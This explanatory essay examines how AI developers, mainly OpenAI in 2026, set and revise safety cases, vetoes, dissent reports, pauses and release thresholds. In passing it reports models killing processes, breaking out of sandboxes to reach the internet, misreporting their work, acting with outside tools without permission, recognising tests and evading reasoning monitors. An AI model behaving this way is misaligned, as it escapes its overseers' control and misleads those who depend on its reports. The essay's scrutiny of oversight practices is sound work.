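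A developer can change its safety rules without relaxing them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI rewriting its safety rules in August, just as its models reached the highest level of cyber capability those rules defined. The timing looks suspicious, but the company was also tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. Reviewers can test whether the rules were relaxed by checking if the model would have passed under the old ones.

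Another sign is that doubts move from "open" to "accepted" without new evidence or reasons from a named person. A developer can get the same effect by rating problems as minor. OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill in its computing environment, though the command timed out before it ran.

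OpenAI may have been right, since the command could reach only that one environment. But the rating should reflect what the command could have done, and luck should not count in the model's favour. thezvi similarly criticises OpenAI's later guidelines, arguing that an attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it.

Finally, a developer may put its release date ahead of the review. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees thought nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

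David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and described a similar pressure. Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes him saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Any company needs a planned launch date, so having one matters less than whether the reviewers can delay it.

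### What to write down before the result

All these signs are easier to see if the developer recorded its rules before it knew the result. Here is an invented example for a coding tool:

> We will release the tool to customers on 1 March if it exceeds its permissions in no more than 2 of 1,000 test tasks and our monitor catches at least 95% of planted attempts. If either condition is not met, we will keep the tool inside the company. The head of safety, the head of security and the chief scientist can each veto the release. A critic from another team will write a dissent, and we will publish it with our reply. If the chief executive overrules a veto, we will publish the reason within a week. This approval expires on 1 June.

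Setting the pass marks first stops the developer from choosing the test the model happened to pass. The expiry date stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent, because somebody has to approve it again. The dissent lets outsiders see the strongest objection, which they could not learn from a document written to support the release.

The rules allow an override because a veto can be mistaken. A model may miss a required threshold because a test is broken, or a delay may leave customers with an older version that attackers already know how to exploit. Having to publish the reason for each override makes a poor one more embarrassing and lets outsiders count them. If every launch needs an override, the vetoes are only advisory.

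A developer can still set the pass marks low enough for any model to meet, so outsiders need to see them early enough to object.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that include several of these rules. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim that its current documents meet that standard. It describes the guidelines as initial and expects to change them.

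The safety cases apply to reinforcement learning runs. Before a run starts or continues, the training team has to document how it will keep the training from encouraging bad behaviour, contain the model, and monitor it. According to 卜, a different team member then looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run.

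Once the run is under way, it pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to incidents, and OpenAI considers safety in performance reviews.

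The automatic pause is the best protection against a convenient reinterpretation, because the run stops even if nobody admits that the argument has failed. OpenAI has also built a control that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, halts further model output from research work within 35 seconds of someone giving the order. OpenAI put the control in the systems that run its models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

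The vetoes depend more on people. The veto holders are all managers at a company that wants the run to succeed. thezvi would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. There is also no stated level of risk at which a veto holder has to refuse, so two holders could apply very different standards, and one holder's standard could change from month to month.

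A dissent report is useful only if its author isn't afraid to write it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company says in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may influence how blunt other employees are. OpenAI has also reorganised its safety staff, a change it described as streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

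Legitimacy is the problem the guidelines address least. After a serious incident, OpenAI has to publish its findings and the changes it makes, and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible. The internal oversight committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. But the guidelines mention no duty to publish the safety case, the dissent or the reasons for approving a run before anything has gone wrong. The public would therefore hear that a run had a safety case without learning that a colleague had written a strong argument against it.

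### From training to release

A safety case for a training run supports a different claim from a case for a release. It has to show that nothing terrible will happen during the run, while the model is sandboxed and monitored. That argument could succeed and still reveal little about what the finished model will do on a customer's computer. If OpenAI says that it now uses safety cases, readers may reasonably but wrongly assume that each model it releases has a safety case for that release.

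OpenAI has separate rules for release in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to externally deployed models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. On 18 November the company explained how its safeguards change from research to public release. During training, when it is least sure of a model's aims, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

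The post also describes how OpenAI responded when a claim failed. OpenAI writes that the Hugging Face break-in showed it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors all internal use that involves tools.

The network barriers failed again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty setting and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published in mid-November, says the company had only recently resumed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which shows why a developer should publish the conditions for restarting when it announces a pause.

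The rules for moving between stages sound weaker than those for training runs. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and the post doesn't mention individual vetoes or a dissent report for a release, which is the decision the public most needs to be able to check.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

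Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. She said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

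No source attributes the decision to withhold Astra 6.1 to a safety case. Jain and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, attribute it to alignment tests. In its November post, OpenAI mentions the withheld model and the company's new safety cases in neighbouring sentences but doesn't say that one led to the other. The guidelines came out on the same day and concern training runs, so they are unlikely to have been the reason for the decision, although OpenAI may already have been using parts of them.

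The episode is therefore evidence that test results can stop a release at a company under heavy commercial pressure, but not that a structured argument would have stopped this one or was needed. A comparison with the previous model was enough, because it is hard to justify releasing an update that is more deceptive than the product it replaces.

That comparison helps less with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the system card, the report published with the model. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also OpenAI's first public model to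 reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement under the company's framework.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it wasn't honest about its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was in one respect less forthcoming about its work than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2's fault may be much milder. But in the statements that Ray, Bloomberg and thezvi quote, OpenAI describes GPT-6.1's faults without saying what standard it had to meet, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met that standard or OpenAI changed it.

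A safety case would be useful here because it would have to explain why roughly the same alignment is good enough for a more capable model. thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the models are getting better at recognising tests while the tasks get harder. OpenAI could answer that it applied its strongest safeguards yet, but readers could judge that reply only if OpenAI also showed how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

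### The argument for going ahead anyway

Greenblatt argues that a more responsible developer may do better to proceed without strong assurance than to pause until it has that assurance. His argument depends on how long the pause would last. He thinks a high-assurance safety case would probably take many years to produce, and that a company that paused alone for that long would no longer be at the frontier. Less careful companies would carry on, and the company that paused could no longer use its own systems to reduce the risk from them.

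Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless rival has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful developer stops, the total risk is 10%. If it continues, its own system adds a separate 2% risk, but its work on defences lowers the rival's risk to 7%. The total is then 1 − (0.98 × 0.93), or about 8.9%, so continuing is safer.

If the careful developer's own risk is 5%, however, the total is nearly 12% and it should have stopped. On these figures, continuing is better only if its own risk is below about 3.2%. A developer whose safety case has failed may no longer have good grounds for saying whether its risk is that low. It doesn't need to show that the risk is tiny, but it still needs some evidence about its own system and evidence that it would use the system to make its rivals safer.

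Every company can also tell itself that it is the responsible one. Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason much the same way, and leaders in general to be more optimistic than he is about how well they run their companies. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing when a company says it must stay ahead for the sake of safety.

He wrote this in January 2025, when few AI companies had officially said that slowing down for safety might ever be good. OpenAI has since paused training and withheld a model, so that part of his evidence is out of date. His prediction that delays would be short still fits, since the pauses and the gap between Astra models lasted days or weeks.

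Even if Greenblatt is right about what a careful developer should do, the developer must not present its document as a showing of safety. It should publish a record of the shortfall. For example:

> We have not shown that this model is safe enough. Our argument failed because the model may have held back in testing. We estimate a 1% to 4% chance that it is dangerous. We are releasing it because, for the reasons below, we think stopping would leave less careful developers in the lead. We will withdraw it if our monitors catch it trying to disable a safeguard.

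The top-level claim is now that release is less dangerous than delay. Critics can challenge this directly by asking for evidence about the rivals or by pointing out that 4% is too high for the argument to work. If the developer had published the failed safety case instead, critics would have spent their time on tests for sandbagging that didn't determine the decision.

An honest record can be used against the developer in court. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT. The motion, which thezvi quotes, relies on OpenAI's admissions that it doesn't fully know how its service works and that the service poses an existential risk. A company lawyer who has read the motion will probably advise against publishing "we have not shown that this model is safe enough". A developer that keeps quiet, or publishes something that only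 looks like a safety case, gives its opponents less to quote. Honest developers would be at less of a disadvantage if every developer had to publish the same kind of record.

### Shared thresholds

Common rules could also weaken the case for going ahead, since a developer loses less by stopping if its rivals have to stop too. OpenAI proposed rules of this kind on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The proposal would limit how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each agreed capability threshold. For the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model.

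Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether its rivals applied similar standards.

A threshold that several companies agree on in advance is harder for one of them to move after a bad result. It would also require the developer to show that its safeguards work before building the next model. GPT-6.2's results suggest that even the first test could be hard to pass if future models keep getting better at evading monitors.

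OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to a TechCrunch report cited by the Greek technology site Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from having a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

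The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Without enforcement, a developer that misses a threshold could still decide for itself that its safeguards are good enough and describe the release as meeting an industry standard. That would make the legitimacy problem worse, because an agreed standard impresses people more than a single company's document does.

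Jackson gives OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could require every member to publish its pass marks, dissents and overrides in the same form. But the companies it judges would also be its founders, so somebody outside them would need the power to refuse a release.
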